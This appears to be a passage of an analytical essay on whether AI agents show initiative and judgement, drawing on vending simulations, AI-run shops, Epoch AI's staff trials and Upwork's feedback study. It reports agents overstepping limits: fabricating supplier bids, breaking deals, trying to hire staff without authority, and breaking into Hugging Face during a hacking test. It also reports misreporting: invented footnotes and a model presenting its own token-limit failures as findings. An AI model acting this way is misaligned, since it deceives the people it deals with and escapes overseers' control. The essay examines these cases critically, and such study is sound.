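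A harness can also contain a lot of its designer's cleverness. With one that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. OpenAI's memory features aren't written for particular games, so this objection applies much less to Astra's score. A better objection is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes that happened with its first two benchmarks, partly because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The private games that produce the official scores differ from the published ones, which reduces the benefit of such training but doesn't eliminate it.

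Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 percent of the levels when run in the adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected this measure of efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Running Astra at its best setting cost about $340 a game, though, compared with about $13 to pay a person to try one.

These results count against Jaeger's prediction that algorithms can't compete where they have to work out the goal themselves. He could reply that each game is still a small world, with fixed rules and a way of winning that somebody decided in advance. ARC Prize concedes this and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A real client can change her mind about what she wants, or not know, and in those cases a system can't discover the goal by clicking.

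### A year in a simulated business

Running a business is more open-ended than winning a game, because there are many ways to make money and no signal that a stage is complete. In Vending-Bench 2, the current version of Andon Labs' simulation, the agent starts the year with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent goes bankrupt after missing ten payments and gets no help from a user. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt ten days later. To earn anything, an agent has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, stock the machine and set prices that suit the season and the weather. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, others fail to deliver, and customers ask for refunds.

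Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 won with an average final balance of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes as a record. Rivals reduce one another's profits, so this balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate. An ordinary shopkeeper might also fall well short of that estimate.

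Still, an agent that trades for a year without instructions has agency by any reasonable standard, though it seems to lack business skill.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff called Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

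Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who argued with it. When someone pointed out that it was giving staff 25 percent off and that nearly all its customers were staff, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also once promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

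Claudius launched a service for ordering unusual items in advance, but a member of staff had suggested it. The Irn-Bru offer is more telling, because spotting it took no initiative. It arrived in a message that included the price, and Claudius didn't take it. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too eager to please, and that it also lacked proper tools and memory.

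Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, the shop mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money, even as it expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models and had software to track customers and see what each item had cost. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most effective changes. Because so many things changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models. The rule about checking came from people who had noticed what was going wrong.

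Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent under Cash, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Nobody had asked them to, but this wasn't initiative, because it didn't help the shop. Adding a boss helped less than a checklist did, possibly because Cash was built on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

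People still had to protect the agents from customers. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system more harshly. Futurism reports that the agent in their newsroom started with $1,000 and went broke buying, among other things, a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

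Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was claiming that people couldn't run the office machine much better than the AI did. He may be right about a vending machine, but his company has since released a product for running businesses with agents, so he isn't a neutral judge.

### A shop with human staff

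For its next, much larger trial, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna's job was to run the shop and manage its two human employees.

Luna worked out most of what opening the shop involved. It researched the neighbourhood, decided what to sell, negotiated with suppliers and ordered the stock. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes an NBC News report in which an Andon Labs employee said Luna also arranged the internet connection, the rubbish collection and the burglar alarm. Nobody had given it a list of these jobs, which an agent that could only follow steps would have needed.

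The shop has still lost money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna calculated that the shop had to take in about $500 a day to break even. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the early losses at about $13,000. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. An SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers and described the stock as a jumble of novelty gifts.

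It isn't clear how much of this is Luna's fault. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the shop's lead clerk said the staff weren't pushing sales, and nobody opened a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. It's also unclear how much of the work Luna does. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk as saying it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

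Axel Backlund, the other founder, has said that Luna can do each of the basic tasks but may lack some strategic element. That fits the stock better than the rubbish collection, because a shop fairly obviously needs its rubbish collected, but it isn't obvious what people in that street would like to buy.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes a café opened by Andon Labs, where an AI agent named Mona had trouble with more ordinary decisions. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It had noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it had enough agency to respond to the problem, but it chose a bad solution.

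### Thinking of the business

Luna's task was to open a shop. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick left even the kind of business up to Claude Fable 5.2. He told it to launch one that would make him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month.

One Useful Thing reports that Fable considered 22 ideas and settled on a service for people who sell equipment to local governments. The service would tell them, before a town invited bids, which parks and water systems the town planned to build or repair. Fable read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. It then began scheduling the regular work and asked whether it could start sending governments public records requests.

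Mollick stopped Fable before it launched the business and asked for a demonstration instead, because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. The business therefore earned no revenue. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had submitted the same plan at the end of a semester. Fable estimated its own chance of success at 20 to 40 percent.

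This is one trial by one person, and planning a business is much easier than running one. Mollick suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to make a real attempt. At 20 minutes a month, he would have earned $5,000 an hour. At three hours a week, he would have earned about $130 an hour, which is still good pay, but he would have been working part-time for the business.

The trial is better evidence about finding problems than about making money. Mollick didn't mention local government, equipment or bids, but Fable found a group of people who lacked some information, saw that the information was already public, and thought of a way to sell it. Mollick also asked Fable to find an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research, and it chose to study what happens when a government changes the fee for registering a company. But in both cases he had asked it to find something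 to do, so it didn't have to notice on its own that something needed doing.

### Help that nobody requested

The PROBE benchmark, from Pasternak and colleagues' *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), comes closer to testing for initiative directly. The agent gets material such as a worker's emails, calendar and documents, and has to search for a problem hidden in them, identify it and choose the right remedy. The best models at the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, managed all three steps in 40 percent of cases. Both are now more than a year old, so today's models may do much better.

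Like DAYJOB's tax tasks, though, PROBE sets the agent looking, so it can't test for initiative completely.

An assistant can also be too proactive. Suppose 5 folders in 100 contain a problem worth raising, and an assistant flags 40 percent of those folders and 10 percent of the others. It will raise 2 real problems and 9 or 10 false alarms, so about five in six of its interruptions will waste someone's time. A firm might well switch such an assistant off. A product may therefore show little initiative because its developers have limited it, in which case its behaviour is a poor guide to what the underlying model could notice.

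In the long trials, the agents had many chances to notice things without a prompt. One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed the worker, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. Luna had forgotten the policy, so poor memory explains at least part of the delay. But a human manager who had forgotten it would probably still have started to question the lateness by about the fifth time.

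*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that within 13 days of the shop's opening, Luna had started a book club and agreed to sell work by local artists on commission. If that is true, the book club is among the better examples of initiative in these trials, because a shop doesn't need one. But nobody seems to have checked the claim, and earlier agents of this kind have described meetings that never happened.

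### Steps that nobody authorised

Agents also do things that nobody asked for or wanted. In the competitive vending test, Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. When somebody told Claudius about shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

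Some unrequested steps have been more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own products, though, and the test covers only one kind of situation in which a model might overstep. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported in 2026 that agents in its tests had taken steps nobody had asked for.

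Most of this looks like persistence at an assigned goal with little regard for its limits. The vending agents had instructions to make more money than their rivals, and making up a bid was one way to do that. Without that instruction, Opus 5 would have had no use for a made-up bid.

Like Opus 5, the analyst was serving somebody else's goal when she checked last quarter's report, so the source of the goal can't be the whole difference between them. How each of them understood the goal matters more. She took the request for a summary as part of the client's larger aim of giving its board accurate papers, while Opus 5 behaved as if nobody cared about anything except the final bank balance. She could also tell the client what she had done and expect thanks, whereas a made-up bid works only if the supplier doesn't find out.

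But these cases are evidence that models can do more than carry out steps somebody has spelled out. Nobody suggested the made-up bids, and seeing that a supplier would lower its price if it believed it had a cheaper competitor takes some of the same alertness as seeing that equipment sellers would pay for early news of a water project. On this evidence, the agents lack the judgement to tell which unrequested actions are welcome more than they lack the ability to think of them.

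If so, developers might find it hard to suppress one kind of step without losing the other. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but was worse at running the business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the next model it reported on, Fable 5, went back to behaving badly and found ways to justify it. Astra is a partial counterexample, because it stayed within its permitted target in every case and had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3. But discovering how to win a game never requires going outside the game. A better test would count both kinds of unrequested step in the same model, to see whether a model that never exceeds its authority would still open last quarter's report without being asked.

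## Whether AI systems show common sense and practical judgement

An agent that makes up bids, or orders eggs for a café without a stove, has plenty of ideas but chooses badly among them. To find out whether newer models choose better, researchers need a way to measure common sense and judgement. For years they relied mostly on short questions, which turned out to be easier for machines than the decisions in an ordinary job.

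### Pronouns and melting ice

The sentence about the city council and the demonstrators, together with its one-word variant, is a Winograd schema. The computer scientist Terry Winograd published it in 1972, and in 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using a collection of such pairs to test machines for common sense. A program that relied on grammar alone would get half the questions right.

In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 percent on a related set of questions. By 2019, language models with extra training on this kind of question scored above 90 percent. Davis, Marcus and three colleagues reviewed the episode in a 2022 paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

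Researchers had hoped that a program could pass only if it had everyday knowledge. But a model that has processed billions of sentences may be able to pass without it, because a phrase like "feared violence" could appear near words for officials more often than near words for protesters. Google Translate used a similar shortcut with the telephone on the desk. The high scores show that a machine can answer these questions without anyone first writing down everyday facts by hand, but they are weaker evidence that it knows facts that few texts mention.

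SimpleBench, a set of trick questions from 2024, focuses on cases where the obvious approach fails. In one sample question, someone puts ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the model has to say how many whole cubes are left. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, but the question includes numbers that make it look like an arithmetic problem. When the test came out, the best model scored about 42 percent and a small group of people scored about 84 percent. Those models are now several generations old, so the gap doesn't show how current models compare with people.

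Even a perfect score would leave much uncertain about a system's practical judgement, because anyone taking a test full of trick questions soon learns to look for a trick in each one. The analyst had no such cue in the client's email that two digits might be swapped. Real work also combines common sense with knowledge of the trade and a feeling for what the reader needs. Some researchers have therefore tried the cruder method of giving a model tasks from their own jobs and seeing whether they would use the results.

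### A researcher tries to hand over his job

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get an AI agent to do three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done and that he expected to be difficult for AI. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and wouldn't have used any of the results.

| Task | What the agent produced | Ho's estimate of the chance of success by the end of 2026 | When he expected the chance to reach 50% |
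|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | A working page with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | A readable draft with so many small faults that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | The main text on one of the sites, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

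The economic model behind the web page has more than forty adjustable settings. Claude Code had access to the research paper and the original page, and it built a page that looked good. But many of the new page's predictions were far from the official ones, including much lower growth in the world economy. Entering the same settings in both pages would probably have exposed the problem in minutes. Unlike Claude Code, the analyst compared the wrong figure in her brief with the right one in the attached accounts.

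For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 had the survey data and some of Ho's earlier articles as examples of style. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Claude also claimed that forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test because the subject had received less public attention than mathematics or coding, but Ho could find no evidence for this. Plausible reasons for a forecasting error are easy to think of, so a good analyst would check whether she had evidence for one before including it.

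Ho then sent Claude about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links but also introduced new problems, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. Ho counted the comments as help any writer would get from colleagues, and his forecast for the article allows for the same two rounds.

Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours, most of it tedious. One agent said that a menu hadn't opened when Ho could see it open on the screen. It later tried to copy the article by scrolling through it and reading one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text correctly but left out some footnotes and made up the rest.

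Trouble seeing the screen probably explains more of this than poor judgement does. Ho cites a METR finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to see and operate a screen. A five-hour horizon would therefore shrink to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. If it then doubled twice a year, as METR's figures suggest, it would reach two hours in 2028, which fits Ho's forecast. But trouble seeing the screen doesn't explain the invented footnotes, because a human assistant who couldn't copy the footnotes would normally leave them out and say so.

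Ho found writing the article easier than building the web page would have been, but he expected AI to take longer to master the writing. He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. He also thinks that good writing is hard to score and that AI companies have less reason to work on it. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs with a median of about $70,000. By that estimate, software engineers' total pay is about nine times that of writers.

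### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

By October, Epoch AI had expanded Ho's experiment into a larger set of tests, the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model was given a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

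Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best-performing models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On average, their work met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The leading models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that depended on judgement or on picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

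The most revealing mistake came in an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Many models reason at length before they answer, and the experimenter limits how many tokens each one may produce. Astra set the limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Such a mistake can produce a believable result. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so runs on them would be more likely to hit the limit. If there were 100 questions and all 22 blanks fell among the hardest third, about two-thirds of the hard questions would have no answer, and the models' performance would seem to collapse once problems got difficult. To avoid that conclusion, a researcher has to be suspicious of the blanks, because a model that finds a question too hard usually gives a wrong answer instead of none.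 Astra had the necessary information, since it had chosen the limit itself.

People make this kind of mistake too, and supervisors of new researchers spend a lot of time catching it. Hong and colleagues don't say in their summary how often a new employee would have made it, so the example shows that Astra's judgement failed on something basic, but not that it is worse than a beginner's.

Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when it designed a chart. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it included so much information that the chart no longer communicated well. An Epoch AI designer did the same task and produced a simple, clean chart. Choosing what to leave out is a large part of practical judgement, but here it overlaps with taste, and the standard for a good chart depended partly on Epoch AI's preferences.

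### How much the staff trials can show

In both trials, the people judging the results already knew what they wanted. Ho judged a rewrite of an article he had published, so he almost certainly compared it with his own version. A reader who had never seen the original might have liked Claude's version better than he did. This matters less for the faulty web page and the token limit, because anyone who checked them would agree they were wrong.

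The October standard may also have been stricter than the one for employees. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. But managers revise most first drafts, and the models could not respond to comments. If a new employee with the same background and a single attempt would score 80 percent, the leading models' 65 percent would be much closer to human performance than it appears.

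Eleven tasks is also a small sample. A model that could do one task in five to the required standard would fail all 11 about 9 percent of the time. If a model's task scores typically varied by 20 points around its average, the margin of error on that average would be more than 10 points either way. The trial is therefore too small to establish which of two close models is better.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None of them met the standard for employees, even though two were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a high place on the index doesn't guarantee acceptable work at Epoch AI. The pass-or-fail result alone doesn't show how close the models came, since a model that met 95 percent of the requirements would fail just like one that met 50 percent.

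AI systems show clear signs of improvement, however. In February, Opus 4.5 left the graphs out of its first draft, then put text in the wrong places when Ho asked for them. Epoch AI planned to include a basic chart-making task in the October trial but removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

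Removing tasks that a model can do also holds the average down. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100 percent on the chart task, including it with equal weight would have raised the model's average from 65 to about 68 percent. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, the score could stay near 65 percent for years even as models become able to do more and more of them. New models' scores on the February tasks would be a fairer measure of progress.

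### Judgement in research

Research requires many decisions that nobody can check quickly, such as which idea is worth a month's work. In the October trial, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap between technical skill and research results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their agents did all the engineering on questions from two unpublished papers, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the original authors had already answered the same questions in their own way.

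Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives further evidence from an exercise with teams of experts. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. In the card's account, quoted by thezvi, the teams used the model on two scientific problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth metals.

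Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, and 14 of the 16 on the other, said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 with Opus 5.5.

But no report in these exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic wrote that the model, like earlier ones, showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overstated the originality of small variations on existing work, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered most.

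The estimated labour saving therefore nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, while the complaint about judgement stayed much the same. This is some, though not strong, evidence that labour saving and judgement can improve at different speeds, because Anthropic gave a number for the labour but only described the judgement. Failures of judgement could have halved and still seemed pervasive to an expert who kept running into them. The 16-hour limit and the teams' problems with the software around the model may also have contributed to the low feasibility scores.

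Misjudging originality would be a serious handicap for a machine that chose its own projects. Suppose only 2 of its 20 ideas are new, but it describes those 2 and 10 others as new. A scientist who knows the field could reject the 10 in an afternoon. A machine working alone might spend a month on each of the 12, and would most likely waste several months before it reached a new one.

The same model does very well where results are easy to check. Thezvi reports that METR considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Some of those tasks may well have required judgement, such as when to abandon an approach, but somebody had chosen the questions and could recognise a solution.

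### Judgement when the rules are fixed

A game defines what counts as success, so researchers can judge the quality of a player's decisions without having to settle that question. In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower and fights monsters with a deck of cards, choosing new cards and a route on the way. A card that helps in the next fight may be useless ten fights later, so the player must keep weighing immediate safety against the strength of the deck near the top.

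Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of their attempts at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

The game is nearly ten years old, so the models could have learned a lot of advice about it from their training text. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of its attempts at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95 percent for top players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, so 35 percent isn't an improvement on 17 percent. Still, a model that had only memorised advice about the old game would probably have done worse.

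These players are among the best in the world, and an ordinary player would also lose most games at the hardest setting. The results suggest that models can make long chains of sensible trade-offs when the rules are fixed and winning is clearly defined. A card game seldom requires the kind of judgement Astra needed when it misread its own experiment. Astra had the patience and the ability to plan, but it did not notice that the token limit, which was outside the question, was producing the answer.

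### Working out what the user wanted

People who use the newest models disagree about how well the models understand loosely worded requests. Ethan Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys and a knob, and asked it to turn the device into a games console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for this. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games, all on the first try.

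Mollick was impressed that Fable understood at once what he wanted, and that the games suited such a limited device. Designing a safe-cracking game around a knob takes some sense of what people would enjoy. But he had asked to be entertained, and that is easier to satisfy than a client's request for one particular document. He thinks the remaining gaps between AI and human experts are harder to describe because they no longer involve simple errors or made-up facts.

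GPT-6.2 Astra, the other model at the top of Epoch AI's index, made the opposite impression on thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says it has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, a problem he thought models no longer had. He also finds that it often does more than the user asked. Most of the reactions he had seen were negative, though some people liked it.

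He adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Training against such a grader could make the model's judgement worse. For example, if reports that cover more points earned higher marks, a user who asked a narrow question might get ten pages. thezvi is judging from the model's behaviour, so it is a guess that OpenAI's training had this effect.

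Altman acknowledged at the release that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with". A model can be unpleasant to work with and still have sound judgement, so this only partly supports the criticism. But if users are right that the new Astra understands them less well than some earlier models did, practical judgement doesn't always improve with scores on hard problems. To check, someone would have to give old and new models the same loosely worded requests and have users judge the results blind.

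### When to ask

An agent that can't tell what a user wants could ask. The analyst emailed her client about the missing deadline but not about the typeface, and a simple rule accounts for both decisions:

> ask if p × L > c

- p is the chance that her best guess is wrong.
- L is what a wrong guess would cost.
- c is what the question costs, including the delay and the client's irritation.

Suppose asking a question costs £30. If there is a 20 percent chance that she has guessed the deadline wrongly, and missing it would cost £2,000, the expected loss is £400, so she should ask. She might be even less sure about the typeface, with a 50 percent chance of choosing one the client doesn't like. But if changing it later would cost only £10, the expected loss is £5, so she should pick one without asking.

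Being unsure is therefore not enough reason to ask. The agent also has to know what a mistake would cost, which takes common sense about clients and boards, and how likely it is to be wrong. An agent that put the chance of a wrong deadline at 1 percent instead of 20 would calculate an expected loss of £20 and not ask. The Mythos 5.2 card found poor calibration about originality rather than deadlines, but the same kind of overconfidence about deadlines would make an agent guess when it should ask.

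The staff trials can't measure whether a model asks for missing details when it should. The October trial allowed no human help, so a model that detected a gap in its instructions still had to guess. Ho's comments reached Claude only after it had written a draft. A fair test would use pairs of briefs that are identical except that one lacks a detail, and would count both unnecessary questions and failures to ask necessary ones.

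In Ho's third task, ChatGPT's cursor at one point hovered over the button that would have published the article, with its made-up footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. Nothing happened, and Ho was able to step in. Nobody can recall an email from ten thousand inboxes, so even a small chance of a mistake would justify almost any delay to check with Ho before pressing the button.

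## Whether people, software and firms can supply the missing traits

Ho was watching the screen as the agent typed, so he could supply the caution the agent lacked and step in before the article went out. A firm may not care which of them had the judgement, as long as the two together do good work for less than a person working alone would cost. This kind of help is cheaper when somebody provides it once and software repeats it on every job than when a person has to provide it afresh each time.

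### A second agent as critic

The July tests on freelance projects used a cheap form of help, a loop between a worker agent and a critic agent. Because worker agents tend to overrate their own output, the Center for AI Safety told the critic to review each piece of work as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the result with the brief. The worker then revises, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves the work or the project's budget, usually $50, runs out.

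The Center found the loop especially useful and reports that it improved results, but doesn't say by how much. The same tests also used newer models, more time and more software, so it's unclear how much of the rise in pass rates came from the critic. Measuring the critic's effect would require running one model on the same projects twice with the same budget, once with part of the money spent on a critic and once with all of it spent on the worker revising alone. If the budgets differed, any improvement might come from the extra spending rather than the second opinion.

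A critic could help a worker fix faults, but one with the same blind spots as the worker is much less useful than one with different blind spots. Suppose a draft has four faults, any of which would make a client reject it. In each round, the critic has a 50 percent chance of spotting each remaining fault, and the worker fixes whatever the critic spots. After three rounds, each fault has a one in eight chance of surviving, and there is a 59 percent chance that all four are gone. But if the critic can never see one of the faults, the client will reject the work however many rounds there are.

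Results from the Center's automated judge suggest that the blind spots are often shared. The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while human graders accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. A critic with similar weaknesses could still help by detecting an empty folder or a video that stopped early. It would be worse at deciding when the work was finished, which is the critic's job in the loop.

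Adding a critic took some judgement too, but people had to exercise it only once. They noticed that agents overrated their work, and every later project got a review. The rule that made Claudius check prices before quoting them also required judgement only once. The analyst's firm could write a similar rule that whoever corrects an error must look for the same error in everything the client already has. An agent that followed it would open last quarter's report without any initiative of its own.

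Somebody has to think of the rule, though, and people usually do so after something has gone wrong. A broader instruction, such as "tell the client about anything it would want to know", covers mistakes nobody has made yet. But the agent then has to decide what the client would want to know, which takes the judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

### One round of feedback from an expert

In *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork tested how much a person's comments help an AI agent, using 322 jobs that clients had posted, accepted and paid for. Experienced freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 requirements and labelled some of them critical or important. An agent passed a job only if it met every requirement with either label. When it failed, a freelancer explained which requirements it had missed and why, and in most cases the agent got another attempt.

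| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback | Share of second attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Each model's completion rate was 11 to 14 percentage points higher with feedback. *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, reports that Upwork advertises this as an improvement of up to 70 percent. That figure is correct for GPT-5 but mostly reflects its low starting point. Claude's largest increase was in data science, from 64 to 93 percent, but there were only 14 such jobs, so it completed just four more. Its completion rate in administrative support rose only from 21 to 27 percent.

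Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the experts' feedback, because they didn't let agents retry the failed jobs without it. An agent that completes a job half the time will often succeed on a second attempt without any help. The experts also wrote their comments against the same list of requirements that decided whether the second attempt passed, so the agents got more specific guidance than they would from a client who says only that a report doesn't feel right.

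The easiest way to fix the experiment would be to divide the failed jobs at random into four groups and have agents retry them. One group of agents would get no feedback, another would be told only that they had failed, a third would get comments from an AI critic and the last would get comments from an expert. If the AI critic's comments helped nearly as much as the expert's, firms could supply this part of judgement with software.

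Yi and colleagues also give a formula for when feedback is worth paying for:

> break-even value of the job = extra cost of feedback / extra chance of success

People Managing People reports that runs with feedback took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 for an agent working alone. If an expert paid $60 an hour spent all of the extra 10.9 minutes on the job, the feedback would cost $10.90. Claude's success rate was 11.5 percentage points higher with feedback, so the feedback would be worth buying for any job worth more than about $95. The reviewers had together earned a little over $1 million on Upwork for 96,000 hours of work, or just over $10 an hour. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about $16.

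The true threshold could be higher or lower. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, which needs no expert. But somebody has to check the first attempt before using it anyway, so part of the reviewing time isn't extra. About half the jobs still failed after Claude received feedback, and the client would then have to pay for a person to do the work or for another round. Yi and colleagues tried a second round for Claude and fitted a curve that levels off at 57 percent. The curve has as many adjustable numbers as results to fit, so this limit is little better than a guess.

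Feedback also can't always make up for a lack of access to information. One sample job that Upwork published was to pick out the American companies in a spreadsheet of mobile apps and find two to four marketing contacts at each. The agent failed both alone and with an expert's guidance. The agents in the study had no web access, and comments on a draft could not have supplied the contacts' names unless the expert looked them up herself.

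Today's agents have the web and much better models, so the completion rates are out of date. But the choice of jobs raised those rates. Upwork chose simple jobs with a fixed price and a single delivery, and its experts checked that each post contained all the information needed, so people had supplied much of the direction before the agents started. The reviewers all had perfect ratings on the site. People Managing People points out that the study had no group of less experienced reviewers, although a busy firm may well assign reviews to whoever is free.

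In principle, an agent could find its own expert. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that clients' agents had begun to post job advertisements on Upwork for tasks they couldn't complete. The agents weren't having much success, according to the chief executive, Hayden Brown, who expects the practice to grow and whose company would profit if it did. To hire help, an agent has to recognise that it needs some, which is difficult for the agents that most need a reviewer, those that overrate their own work.

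### Programmers and their reviewers

Software companies are the best place to see what happens when people supply AI agents with direction and judgement every day, because they have used agents for longer than most firms and their tools record who changed which code and when.

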